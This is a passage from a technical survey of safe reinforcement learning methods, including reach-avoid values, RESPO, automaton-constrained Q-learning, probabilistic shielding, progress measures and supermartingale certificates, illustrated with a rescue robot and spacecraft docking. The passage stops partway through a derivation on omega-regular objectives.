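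The discounted safety value is too optimistic because the extra term $g(s)$ in its recursion leaves out all later failures. The discounted reach-avoid value is too pessimistic because the extra term in its recursion, $\max\{l(s), g(s)\}$, is the result of stopping immediately, which is never better than the best choice of $\tau$. If both margins take only the values $+1$ and $-1$, a state from which the robot can safely reach the target in $n$ steps has the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$. The discount factor therefore acts as a deadline, and the method accepts only targets within 68 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and within 6,931 steps for $\gamma = 0.9999$.

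Hsu and colleagues first tested the method on a particle that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer sideways. In a world with two thin obstacles, the learned policy reached the target from nearly every position where this was possible. Ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for collisions, failed from positions behind the obstacles. However, ordinary Q-learning used $\gamma = 0.95$ and the reach-avoid method used 0.9999, so Q-learning's shorter horizon may explain part of the difference.

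With neural networks, the learned values were no longer reliably pessimistic. For a simulated car, the rate of false successes (states where the network predicted success but its policy failed) was 6.6% with a high turning rate and 7.9% with a low one. It was 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. For the single car, Hsu and colleagues also tried ignoring the predicted value and simulating the learned policy from each state, which removes false successes if the simulator is accurate. The same simulation can protect a robot that follows some other policy. Before each action, the robot checks whether the reach-avoid policy would still succeed afterwards, and if not, it switches to that policy.

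This theory covers deterministic systems and a single visit to the target. For a response requirement such as rescuing each person who falls in, it therefore covers one rescue, and the next fall starts a new problem.

### Safety values as constraints on the reward

The delivery robot also has to earn reward. Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (2022) maximises reward subject to a limit on the worst moment. As Ganai and colleagues describe it, the method distinguishes feasible starting states, from which some policy can avoid every violation, from infeasible ones. Let $h(s) \ge 0$ be the cost of being in state $s$, and let $V_h^\pi(s)$ be the largest cost on the run from $s$ under policy $\pi$. From feasible states the policy should earn as much as possible with

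$$V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \quad \text{for every feasible starting state } s,$$

and from infeasible states it should minimise $V_h^\pi(s)$. Each state has its own multiplier, so the constraint also protects a person at a remote bend of the river where people rarely fall in.

The maximum works poorly as an objective once a constraint has been violated. Suppose $h$ is the number of people whose rescue is overdue, and three are overdue at the start. The largest cost is then 3 even if the robot rescues all of them soon afterwards, so the robot has no incentive to hurry and could leave two of them in the water forever without raising the maximum. Ganai and colleagues add that the method is limited to deterministic policies in deterministic environments. In a random environment, nearly every state carries some risk, so hardly any state would count as feasible.

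Their own method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), replaces the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a probability. Let $\phi^\pi(s)$ be the probability that a run from $s$ under policy $\pi$ ever violates the constraint. It satisfies

$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\; \mathbb{E}\,\phi^\pi(s')\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere. For a reduced response requirement, $\phi^\pi$ is the probability of reaching $\bot$, the same quantity as the undiscounted cost estimate in the previous section.

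RESPO uses this probability to shift between two aims. Let $\phi^*(s)$ be the violation probability under a policy that minimises the expected discounted cost $V_c$, and let $V$ be the expected discounted reward. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\phi^*(s))\,V^\pi(s) - \phi^*(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\big],$$

together with a Lagrangian penalty that pushes $V_c$ towards zero and has weight $1-\phi^*$. Where violations are avoidable, the policy pursues reward without incurring costs. Where they are certain, it only minimises the cost. Because that cost is a sum, each of the three overdue people gives the robot a separate reason to hurry.

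Since $\phi^*$ is unknown in advance, the algorithm learns an estimate during training. The estimate must change more slowly than the policy but faster than the multiplier. Changing more slowly than the policy lets it reflect what a safe policy could achieve rather than what the current one does. Ganai and colleagues prove that, under this and other conditions, the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy in finite MDPs. In their experiments, updating the estimate faster or more slowly reduced the reward.

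The experiments tested RESPO on six simulated tasks, including pressing buttons among moving obstacles, flying a drone in a circle and running under a speed limit. RESPO usually earned the most reward among the constrained methods while causing few violations, and it caused none in the running task. In the button task, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning earned slightly more reward but caused over three times as many violations. The results support using RESPO where zero violations is a sensible aim, although most of its policies still caused some.

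RESPO doesn't let the designer choose an acceptable violation probability. For any finite deadline, the robot with the rope has some risk of missing it, so its expected cost is always positive and the multiplier keeps rising until it reaches a preset limit. The robot may then give up many deliveries for a tiny reduction in risk.

### Automaton constrained Q-learning

Many tasks have several stages with different safety rules. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) trains a single policy for all stages of such a task. It translates a temporal-logic formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton and derives two things for each automaton state $q$.

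The safety condition $S(q)$ requires that no transition from $q$ to a dead end occur, where a dead end is a part of the automaton from which no accepting state is reachable. The remaining transitions out of $q$ represent progress, and the places the robot has to reach to trigger them become its list of goals $G(q)$.

Suppose the robot has to fetch a rope from either of two huts without using a flooded path, and then go to the person. Once it has the rope, it may use the path. The automaton has the same form as an example in the paper:

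| Automaton state | Safety condition | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for a rope | Stay off the flooded path | Either hut |
| Carrying a rope | None | The person |
| Arrived (accepting) | None | The person |

The learner observes the robot's state, the current goals and the automaton state, which together form a state $x$ of the product MDP. It receives a reward $r$ of 1 for each step in an accepting state. It also receives a safety signal $c$, which is positive while the robot satisfies $S(q)$ and negative otherwise. The magnitude of $c$ shows how far the robot is from the boundary. Since positive now means safe, the worst moment is when $c$ is lowest.

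ACQL learns one function $Q^r$ for the reward and another, $Q^c$, for safety. After a step from $x$ to $x'$, it moves them towards the targets

$$y^r = r + \gamma\, Q^r(x', \pi(x')), \qquad y^c = (1-\gamma_c)\,c + \gamma_c \min\{c,\; Q^c(x', \pi(x'))\}.$$

The policy then chooses the most rewarding action among those that appear safe:

$$\pi(x) = \arg\max_{a:\; Q^c(x,a) > 0} Q^r(x,a).$$

If no action appears safe, it takes the one with the highest $Q^c$.

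Rewards are rare early in training, so ACQL also uses hindsight experience replay. When a run ends in the wrong place, the learner stores it as if that place had been the goal. A robot that fails to reach the hut still learns how to reach the spot where it ended up.

Manganaris and colleagues prove convergence for finite MDPs if $\gamma_c$ approaches 1 slowly enough, but in their experiments they had to cap $\gamma_c$ at 0.98 to learn accurate safety values. If $c$ only takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, this cap hides any failure more than 34 decisions ahead.

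The constraint also limits the expected minimum of $c$, which is an average over runs. If the minimum is $0.5$ in 90% of runs and $-0.9$ in the rest, the average is $0.36$, and the policy satisfies the constraint although it fails in a tenth of its runs. The recursion can also overestimate this average. Suppose $c$ is $0.2$ now and $1$ at the next step, after which it either stays at $1$ or drops to $-0.5$ with equal probability. The expected minimum is $-0.15$, but the recursion first averages the later outcomes to $0.25$ and then takes the minimum with $0.2$, so it returns $0.2$. The convergence proof treats the two quantities as equal, which is correct if the environment and policy are deterministic but not in general. A two-valued signal would avoid the recursion's error, for the same reason that RESPO's recursion is exact.

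The experiments used a simulated point mass, quadcopter and four-legged "ant". One baseline, CRM-RS, trains a policy on the automaton with shaped rewards and ends the run after a safety violation. The other, the Logical Options Framework (LOF), learns a separate policy for each goal, with a large penalty for violations. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs, in the order ACQL / LOF / CRM-RS.

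| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 84 / 99 / 0 | 100 / 99 / 0 | 99 / 91 / 1 |
| Two goals in any order | 99 / 100 / 61 | 93 / 93 / 0 | 99 / 76 / 3 |
| One goal, forbidden region | 100 / 0 / 4 | 95 / 15 / 3 | 85 / 9 / 4 |
| Two goals, region forbidden until the first | 60 / 0 / 3 | 98 / 0 / 0 | 88 / 0 / 0 |
| Endless loop, forbidden region | 63 / 0 / 0 | 83 / 0 / 0 | 78 / 0 / 0 |

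LOF matched ACQL on most tasks without a forbidden region but almost never succeeded on tasks with one. ACQL was not always reliable either. Its 60% success rate for the point mass has a standard deviation of 54.8 points, which is what three perfect training runs and two complete failures would produce.

Two further tests show that ACQL's advantage depends on both hindsight replay and its worst-moment measure of safety. Without hindsight replay, average success on all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When a discounted sum of costs replaced the worst-moment measure, success on the tasks with a forbidden region fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. (The main results imply a starting figure of about 87% rather than 75.4%, but the drop is very large either way.) Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to visit three points inside a cabinet without touching the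 walls or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on the real arm.

The loop task is the only one with an endless liveness requirement, but the experiment counted a 1,000-step episode as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop. A robot that stopped safely after its first loop would therefore pass.

ACQL can't represent requirements that need more than a deterministic Büchi automaton, such as "from some point on, the bridge stays clear forever". It can represent the response requirement $G(c \to F e)$, but the automaton has only two states, "idle" and "waiting", with no dead end, so both safety conditions are empty. The rescue becomes a goal that earns reward, and ACQL has no separate delivery reward for the duty to constrain. A deadline adds a dead end, but a safety condition then applies only at the last permitted step, when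 the rescue must happen. Enforcement at earlier steps depends on $Q^c$ propagating the danger back through the whole wait, which is difficult with $\gamma_c$ capped at 0.98.

### Blocking actions that make the error state unavoidable

A shield can enforce a deadline during training. In a deterministic system, it blocks every action after which the robot can no longer avoid $\bot$. Suppose the robot is in cell 1 of the corridor when a person falls in near cell 5, and the deadline is six steps. The robot needs four steps to get there, so it may first walk to cell 2 and back. After that, the shield blocks every move except those towards the person. It can force the robot to rescue the person because it computes the blocked actions from a model that includes the route. Without a deadline, the shield could stop the robot from dropping its only rope, but not from delivering packages forever instead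 of attempting the rescue.

In a random environment, the shield needs the lowest probability $\beta(s)$ with which any policy reaches $\bot$ from $s$. This is the smallest solution of

$$\beta(\bot) = 1, \qquad \beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s') \quad \text{for } s \ne \bot.$$

A shield that blocks every action leading to an average $\beta$ above a fixed limit $\delta$ can be too loose or too strict. It is too loose if the robot can take a new 1% risk at every step, because the robot will probably have failed after 100 steps. It is too strict if the robot has 21 throws of the rope left and the limit is 0.01. The risk of never succeeding is then 0.0092, which is below the limit, but if the next throw fails, the risk rises to 0.0115 and the shield blocks every action, including further throws.

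Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve both problems by adding a risk allowance $q$ to the state. It starts at $\delta$. With each action $a$, the agent also chooses an allowance $\alpha(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$\alpha(s') \ge \beta(s') \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\alpha(s') \le q.$$

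The agent may also randomise between actions as long as the average allowance stays within $q$. The average allowance therefore never rises above $\delta$. The allowance must be 1 in $\bot$, so the probability of being in $\bot$ at any step is at most $\delta$. The probability of ever entering $\bot$ is also at most $\delta$, since no run leaves it.

Suppose the robot stands at the bank with 30 steps left, $\delta = 0.01$, and nobody else will fall in. It can spend nine steps on something else, but then it has to throw, with 21 throws left. If the throw succeeds, the robot needs no further allowance, so all of it can go to the case of failure, where it becomes $0.01/0.8 = 0.0125$. This covers the risk of 0.0115 with 20 throws left, so the robot can continue.

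Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the shielded MDP satisfies the limit, so the robot stays within it throughout training. If the shield uses the exact $\beta$, the best policy under the shield is also the best among all policies that satisfy the limit. An approximation of $\beta$ must never underestimate the risk. The usual way to compute $\beta$ starts from 0 and approaches the true value from below, so they use interval iteration, which also produces upper bounds.

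The shield requires the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, but not the rewards. The model of a Pac-Man game could therefore leave out the coins, but it still had over 100,000 states. In a streaming task with a 20-packet buffer, the agent could choose fast transmission at most 20 times in 40 steps, and the model included a counter much like the one for a deadline. In all tasks, a PPO learner with the shield kept to its limit during and after training. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also learned to stay within the limits but collected less reward. On a slippery bridge over lava, the shielded learner took much longer to converge than unshielded PPO, which went straight across the lava.

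Repeated requests remain a problem. If people keep falling in forever and every throw can miss, $\beta$ is 1 everywhere, so no limit below 1 is achievable.

### Shielding with a learned model

*RECREG* requires less knowledge of the environment. It trains a task policy for reward and a backup policy that minimises the probability of reaching $\bot$. At step $t$, the shield accepts the task policy's action if the probability of reaching $\bot$ would be below $\varepsilon_t$ with the backup policy taking over from the next step. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The limits $\varepsilon_t$ must add up to at most $\varepsilon$, the permitted probability of a violation.

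When the shield rejects an action, the learner assigns that action a value of 0. Otherwise the task policy might keep proposing dangerous actions with high estimated rewards. This works only if rewards are never negative. If a robot receives a negative reward for the energy it loses at every step, for example, it would prefer rejected actions because their value of 0 is higher than the negative values of allowed ones.

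The method has three modes:

- **Exact.** The designer supplies all transition probabilities, and the guarantee applies from the first training step.
- **Model-based.** The learner estimates the probabilities from experience. The guarantee requires it to have tried every action in every state on the order of $(H/\varepsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$ times, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, $\varepsilon'$ is a tolerance below $\varepsilon_t$, and $\delta$ is here the probability that the estimates are too inaccurate.
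- **Model-free.** The learner estimates the risk directly with a recursion like RESPO's, over $H$ steps. The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless training.

For 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 20$, $\varepsilon' = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the model-based expression is about $4 \times 10^{11}$, ignoring constant factors. This guarantee therefore doesn't explain the good experimental results.

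The theorem behind all three modes states that the shielded policy violates the requirement with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the backup policy's risk at the start is below $\varepsilon$. The proof omits the risk on steps where the backup policy acts. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and each of two steps has a limit of 0.005. On the first step, every action carries a risk of 0.009, so the backup policy acts. On the second step, the shield accepts an action with a risk of 0.004, which brings the total to about 0.013. A corrected bound is the backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the step limits $\varepsilon_t$, because only an accepted action can raise the expected risk, and by at most $\varepsilon_t$. For the robot with 21 throws, the starting risk is 0.0092, so the step limits must sum to less than 0.0008 to keep the bound below 0.01.

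How the designer divides the risk also affects how many deliveries the robot can make. If the designer spreads $\varepsilon = 0.01$ evenly over 500 steps, each $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.00002. The robot can then make a delivery only if at least 49 throws would remain afterwards, compared with 21 under probabilistic shielding. *RECREG* therefore also describes a running budget, which subtracts only the risk of an immediate violation at each step.

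*RECREG* compares its exact mode with probabilistic shielding. Each entry gives the reward followed by the observed probability of staying safe.

| Environment | Required safety | *RECREG*, exact mode | Probabilistic shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 / 0.951 | −26.0 / 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.000 | 0.93 / 0.978 |
| Coloured zones with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 / 0.997 | 19.0 / 0.985 |
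| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 / 0.997 | 0.966 / 0.993 |

Each method falls short of the required safety once, by no more than the reported margin of error. *RECREG* earned more reward in all four environments, although in media streaming it also took more risk. Probabilistic shielding has the better optimality guarantee, but its agent must learn to choose an allowance for every possible next state as well as an action. *RECREG* attributes shielding's lower rewards to this larger set of choices.

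## Requiring measurable progress at every step

With a deadline, the robot is penalized only once, at the end of a wait, for a mistake it may have made hundreds of steps earlier. If the designer can measure how close the robot is to a rescue, they can check for progress at every step instead. A robot that has to get closer to the person by at least a fixed amount at each step must eventually reach them, because its distance can't fall below zero.

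### Why a falling measure forces the event

A progress measure is a function $V$ that assigns a number $V(x) \ge 0$ to every state $x$ of the product MDP. The designer also chooses an $\epsilon > 0$ and requires that, whenever the waiting flag is on in $x_t$,

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t) - \epsilon.$$

This is a safety property, because every violation happens at a single step and two consecutive states are enough to recognise it.

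Suppose a run satisfies the condition and a request arrives at step $j$. If the flag stays on for $N$ steps, adding up the $N$ drops gives

$$0 \le V(x_{j+N}) \le V(x_j) - N\epsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{V(x_j)}{\epsilon}.$$

The event therefore occurs within $V(x_j)/\epsilon$ steps of the request, and the run satisfies $G(c \to F e)$. The proof doesn't require the system to be finite or deterministic, or $V$ to be well chosen. With any measure, a robot that neglects someone forever breaks the condition at some step, so the construction passes the first and third of the three tests for a reduction. The second test is that it never flags a run that would have ended in a rescue, and whether it passes depends on $V$.

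The deadline $V(x_j)/\epsilon$ is shorter for a robot that is already near the person. An ordinary deadline of $k$ steps is the special case in which the measure is the time left. It falls by 1 at every step whatever the robot does, so the monitor only has to check whether it has run out. Distance may not fall at every step, but it can't go below zero, so the monitor only has to check that it falls.

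The drop at each step must have a fixed minimum size. A robot that halves its distance to the goal at every step always gets closer but never arrives. But if the event is "the robot is within half a metre of the goal", each step from outside that range covers more than 25 centimetres, so the robot eventually comes within range.

In program verification, $V$ is called a ranking function and supplies the well-foundedness argument that Alpern and Schneider associate with liveness proofs. Control engineers work with a similar function, the Lyapunov function, which is zero at a desired resting point, is positive elsewhere and decreases over time. They can use it to show that a system converges to the resting point, but they need the fixed drop to show that it arrives within finitely many steps.

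### The corridor and a detour

In the corridor, let $V$ be the distance to the person, which is 5 minus the robot's cell number, and let $\epsilon = 1$. A robot that walks straight from cell 1 produces the values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and arrives at step 4, which is the implied deadline. A robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 breaks the condition when it first turns back, at step 3. A loop detector finds the same fault at that step only if it has guessed the right state to record. The monitor needs no memory beyond the waiting flag, so the product MDP is smaller than it would be with a four-step deadline or a loop detector.

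Now suppose the robot is in cell 3 and has to fetch the rope from cell 1 first. Its distance goes 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the monitor raises a false alarm at the first step. Worse, a learner that obeys the condition walks straight to the person and arrives without the rope. The designer can repair this by measuring the remaining route:

$$V = \begin{cases} 5 - \text{cell} & \text{with the rope},\\ (\text{cell} - 1) + 4 & \text{without it}.\end{cases}$$

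The values are then 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. In a deterministic system, any memoryless policy that answers every request has such a measure, which is the number of steps it still needs. But a designer who can compute that number already knows a route, and the measure rules out any slower route.

A weaker condition lets the measure rise for a while, as long as it drops below its starting value by at least $\epsilon$ within $k$ steps. The wait is then at most $k\,V(x_j)/\epsilon$ steps. With plain distance as the measure, the trip for the rope needs $k = 5$, which gives a bound of 10 steps for a rescue that takes 6. The monitor must also store the lowest value so far and how long ago the robot reached it.

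### From the condition to a cost

The designer could send the run to the error state $\bot$ as soon as the measure fails to fall. A gentler option is to charge for the shortfall at each waiting step:

$$C(x_t, x_{t+1}) = \max\{0,\; V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) + \epsilon\}.$$

If these costs add up to $H$ during a wait, the earlier sum becomes

$$N \le \frac{V(x_j) + H}{\epsilon}.$$

In the corridor, a robot that walks from cell 1 to cell 2, back to cell 1 and then on to the person incurs a cost of 2 for the backward step. The bound is $4 + 2 = 6$ steps, which is how long the rescue takes. A robot that moves back and forth forever incurs a cost of 2 on every second step, so its total cost grows without limit.

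The inequality also holds on average, so if the expected undiscounted cost of a wait is at most $B$, the expected wait is at most $(V(x_j) + B)/\epsilon$, and the wait ends with probability 1. This makes the condition an ordinary CMDP constraint. With $V = 0$ everywhere, the cost is $\epsilon$ per step of waiting, so a constraint on total waiting time is another special case. With a useful measure, steps in the right direction have zero cost.

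Requiring progress at every step helps the learner most when the wait is long. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 cells and the robot starts at the far end. If it turns the wrong way, it incurs the progress cost on that step. The cost of missing a 1,000-step deadline would come about 1,000 steps later, and discounting would reduce it to almost nothing. With the progress cost, the robot can learn which direction is better by trying each once.

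The drawback is that the robot has less freedom. With a generous deadline, it could finish a delivery before a rescue, but under the progress condition, every step of that delivery counts as a fault.

A signal that only resembles progress does not guarantee that a system will reach its goal. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) treats liveness as the requirement that a system keep changing. The controller earns a reward whenever quantities such as the system's speed exceed a threshold, while a shield enforces safety. A robot that circles the pond at full speed would earn all of this reward without ever reaching the person.

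### Docking a spacecraft

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove that a spacecraft steered by a neural network in two dimensions eventually docks with another. The network receives the craft's position and velocity and sets the thrust in each direction. Docking means entering a square with sides of 0.7 metres around the target.

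They first tested an existing controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Verification was slow, and in many regions it found counterexamples for every number of steps tried. In one of them the craft moved steadily away from the target and turned round only after many steps. They therefore changed the training:

- The craft started within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and had to come within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.
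- The network no longer received its speed or the current speed limit as separate inputs, which made irregular paths less likely.
- The reward for approaching used the Manhattan distance $|x| + |y|$, which is easier for a verifier to handle than straight-line distance.
- Each hidden layer had 20 neurons, with an activation function made of straight pieces, which most verification tools support.

The retrained craft flew almost directly to the target.

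The proof uses $k$-induction, which checks what happens over $k$ steps from an arbitrary state, so that the result applies again wherever those steps end. The distance can't fall at every step, because a craft that is drifting away must brake first. The property therefore requires either the Manhattan distance or the speed, measured in the same way, to be at least $\epsilon$ lower after $k$ steps.

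The verifier, Marabou, searched for violations among positions up to 25 metres from the target in each coordinate and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. Mandal and colleagues split this space into 71 regions, and the property held in all of them. The necessary $k$ ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The regions near the target were the hardest to verify. Half of the 71 regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes.

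This result shows that the craft must move closer at some step, since otherwise its speed would have to keep falling forever, but it doesn't prove that the craft docks. A craft could move from 10 metres to 9 while speeding up, drift back to 10 while slowing down, and repeat this forever. Either distance or speed falls at each stage, but both keep returning to their earlier values. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave to future work a second property, which requires that once the craft is approaching, it gets closer by at least $\epsilon$ within some number of steps. The craft that moves between 10 and 9 metres also satisfies this property as they write it. A proof of docking needs a single measure that combines distance and speed and always falls. It also needs to show that the craft stays inside the region that the verifier checked.

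Several other approaches failed. Polar coordinates simplified the property, since distance is then a single variable, but made the equations of motion too complicated for the tools. Two methods tried to enclose all possible paths in a chain of sets, one working forwards from the start and the other backwards from the target. The forward method never produced a set that lay inside the target region, and large enough sets of earlier states were difficult to find with the backward method. A fourth method divided the space into cells and looked for cycles among them. It found many, even with smaller cells, including some that the real craft could not follow. Merging nearby states creates false loops, as it also does in a loop detector with a tolerance.

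The most complete results came from a certificate that Mandal and colleagues trained together with the controller and describe in a companion paper. It is a function $V$ with constants $\alpha > \beta \ge \gamma$ such that

- $V$ is at least $\gamma$ everywhere, at most $\beta$ in starting states and at least $\alpha$ in unsafe states,
- in every state outside the target with $V \le \beta$, the next step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$.

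A run that starts at or below $\beta$ stays at or below $\beta$ until it reaches the target, so it can't enter an unsafe state before then. It reaches the target within $(\beta - \gamma)/\epsilon$ steps. The training penalty on sampled states has nearly the same form as the progress cost above. Marabou then checks the conditions, and any counterexamples go back into the training data.

### Progress on average

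A robot that throws a rope and misses is back where it started, so no measure can fall on every throw, but one can fall on average. Let $V = 5$ while the robot stands on the bank and $V = 0$ after the rescue. A throw succeeds with probability 0.2, so the expected value of $V$ after a throw is $0.8 \cdot 5 = 4$, a drop of 1.

A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present one is called a supermartingale. If $V \ge 0$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ in expectation at every waiting step, the same summation as before gives

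$$\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{V(x_j)}{\epsilon}.$$

For the rope, the bound is 5 throws, which equals the true average. The wait therefore ends with probability 1, although no finite deadline is certain to be long enough.

However, a single run no longer shows whether the condition holds, because a throw can miss and leave $V$ at 5 without violating it. To check the condition, the designer needs the transition probabilities or many samples from the same state. The progress cost must also average over outcomes before taking the maximum with zero. If it were computed separately for each outcome, every miss would add 1, and even a robot that always throws would incur an average cost of 4 per rescue.

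For a finite system with a fixed memoryless policy, a suitable measure exists whenever the wait is certain to end, because the expected remaining wait is then finite and can serve as $V$. In an infinite system, a measure may not exist even if the wait is certain to end. For example, a robot that moves left or right with equal probability in an endless corridor reaches the person with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite, so no such measure exists.

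If the robot must also avoid harm on the way, some runs may fail. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, give a certificate for reaching a target with probability at least $p < 1$ without entering an unsafe state first. It is a continuous function $V \ge 0$ with

- $V(x) \le 1$ in every starting state,
- $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ in every unsafe state,
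- $V(x) \ge \mathbb{E}[V(x')] + \epsilon$ in every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

For $p = 0.9$, a run can fail only if $V$ rises from at most 1 to at least 10. By a standard theorem, a non-negative supermartingale starting at 1 reaches 10 with probability at most $1/10$. The fixed expected drop prevents $V$ from staying below 10 forever unless the run reaches the target, so the remaining runs reach the target.

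In the jump example, the robot's jump rescues the person with probability 0.5 and otherwise wrecks the robot. If $V = 1$ before the jump and 0 after a rescue, $V$ decreases in expectation only if its value at the wreck is below 2. This certifies every $p$ below 0.5, so the certified bound can be arbitrarily close to the true probability. Unlike the learned reach-avoid values of the previous section, a certificate has conditions that a separate program can check.

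### Requests that keep coming

These certificates cover one trip to a target. For repeated requests, $V$ must be able to rise again when the next person falls in. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, allow this. For a response requirement, their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t] \le \begin{cases} V(x_t) - \epsilon & \text{if the flag is on},\\ V(x_t) + M & \text{if the flag is off},\end{cases}$$

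for some constant $M$. Each wait then has a finite expected length and ends with probability 1. For the robot with the rope, $M = 5$ is enough if it always waits on the bank. It therefore rescues everyone with probability 1 however many people fall in, whereas over infinitely many requests it would miss any fixed deadline sooner or later.

The general theorem covers the requirement that a run visit a set of states $A$ only finitely often or a set $B$ infinitely often. The measure must fall in expectation in states that are in $A$ but not $B$, may rise by up to $M$ in $B$, and must not rise anywhere else. If $A$ is the set of states where the bridge is blocked and $B$ is empty, the requirement is that the bridge eventually stays clear forever. Streett automata, deterministic machines with several such pairs, can express every requirement in linear temporal logic, and one measure per pair is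 enough for a proof.

Abate and colleagues search for measures of a simple form, such as linear functions, and use a solver to find the coefficients. The same search can also find the controller's parameters. The solver also has to find a set of states that the system never leaves, because the conditions need to hold only there. They solved eleven problems, mostly random walks and models of room temperature, in under 30 seconds each. One controller had to keep a room below 310 kelvin and, if the room got cold infinitely often, also make it hot infinitely often. The search took 29 seconds, or 5 seconds when a shield enforced the upper limit.

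Their method can only prove that a property holds with probability 1. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to any probability $p$ using two functions. One shows that the system stays within a good set with probability at least $p$, and the other shows that the required events keep happening while it stays there.

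Their main example is a random walk that must return to zero or below again and again, but gets stuck if it ever passes 100. The safety function starts at $-8$ or lower and would have to rise to 0 for the walk to fail. It falls by $5/32$ per step on average, and its changes lie within a range of length 1. The probability of failure is then at most

$$\exp\left(\frac{8 \cdot (-8) \cdot 5/32}{1^2}\right) = e^{-10} \approx 0.00005.$$

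The tool certified a probability of 0.9999 in each of eleven tasks on two such walks, taking between 0.4 seconds and three minutes per task. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a correct controller may have no certificate of this kind.

Two papers from 2026 try to make certificates easier to find. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* relaxes the condition that $V$ never be negative, and reports that the search for measures of a fixed form then succeeds much more often. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* lets the measure depend on time as well as the state, and looks for the certificate that proves the highest probability of success.

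### When a learned measure is wrong

For systems too complicated for linear functions, a neural network can learn $V$ alongside the policy. Žikelić and colleagues first train a policy with PPO, then alternate between a learner, which adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the certificate's conditions, and a verifier. The verifier can't test every point of a continuous space, so it tests a grid. At each grid point it requires a slightly larger expected drop in $V$ than the certificate itself does, with a margin based on how quickly the functions can change between points. If a point fails, the learner adds it to its data as a counterexample, and training continues with a finer grid. If no candidate passes within three hours, the result is "Unknown".

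The table shows the highest probability of success that the verifier could prove. The baseline trains the measure only for reaching the target and assesses safety afterwards. The last two columns show the results of starting from a poorly trained policy and adjusting either the measure alone or both networks.

| Task | Joint training | Baseline | Poor policy, measure only | Poor policy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
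| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% | fail | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% | fail | fail |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | fail | fail | 80.9% |

A failure here can mean that the policy or the measure is bad, or that the grid is too coarse. Results improved in two tasks when the policy could change, which suggests that the policy was at least part of the problem. The percentages are lower bounds for the simulated system with its assumed noise, so a stronger current in the real river could invalidate them.

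Without a verifier, the danger depends on how the designer uses the measure. In a deterministic system, a monitor that checks a fixed $V \ge 0$ at every step can raise false alarms but can't miss a robot that waits forever, as the proof above shows. A low average penalty during training doesn't guarantee this. If $V$ falls as required in 999 of 1,000 sampled states and the robot stands still in the other, every run that reaches that state gets stuck there. The designer should also freeze $V$ before relying on it, because retraining it during a run can hide a lack of progress. One version may place cell 3 closer to the rescue than cell 2 and the next may reverse the order, so that a robot shuttling between them appears to make progress at every step.

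## Enforcing eventual events without reducing them to safety

A run fulfils the duty $G(c \to F e)$ exactly when the waiting flag never stays on forever, which means that it is off infinitely often. Deadlines and progress measures replace this condition with a stricter one that a monitor can check. Other methods keep the original condition and either reward the agent for meeting it or push its actions towards the event at run time.

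### A small chance of success at every good step

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) translates a requirement into a Büchi automaton and runs it alongside the MDP. At every marked step, the run jumps with a small probability $\xi$ to an added success state and stays there. The learner's only reward is 1 for reaching this state. For the response requirement, the marked steps are those with the waiting flag off.

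Let $N$ be the number of marked steps on a run of the original product MDP. The run avoids all the jumps with probability $(1-\xi)^N$, which is 0 if $N$ is infinite. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(N = \infty) + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(1 - (1-\xi)^N\big)\,\mathbf{1}[N < \infty]\big].$$

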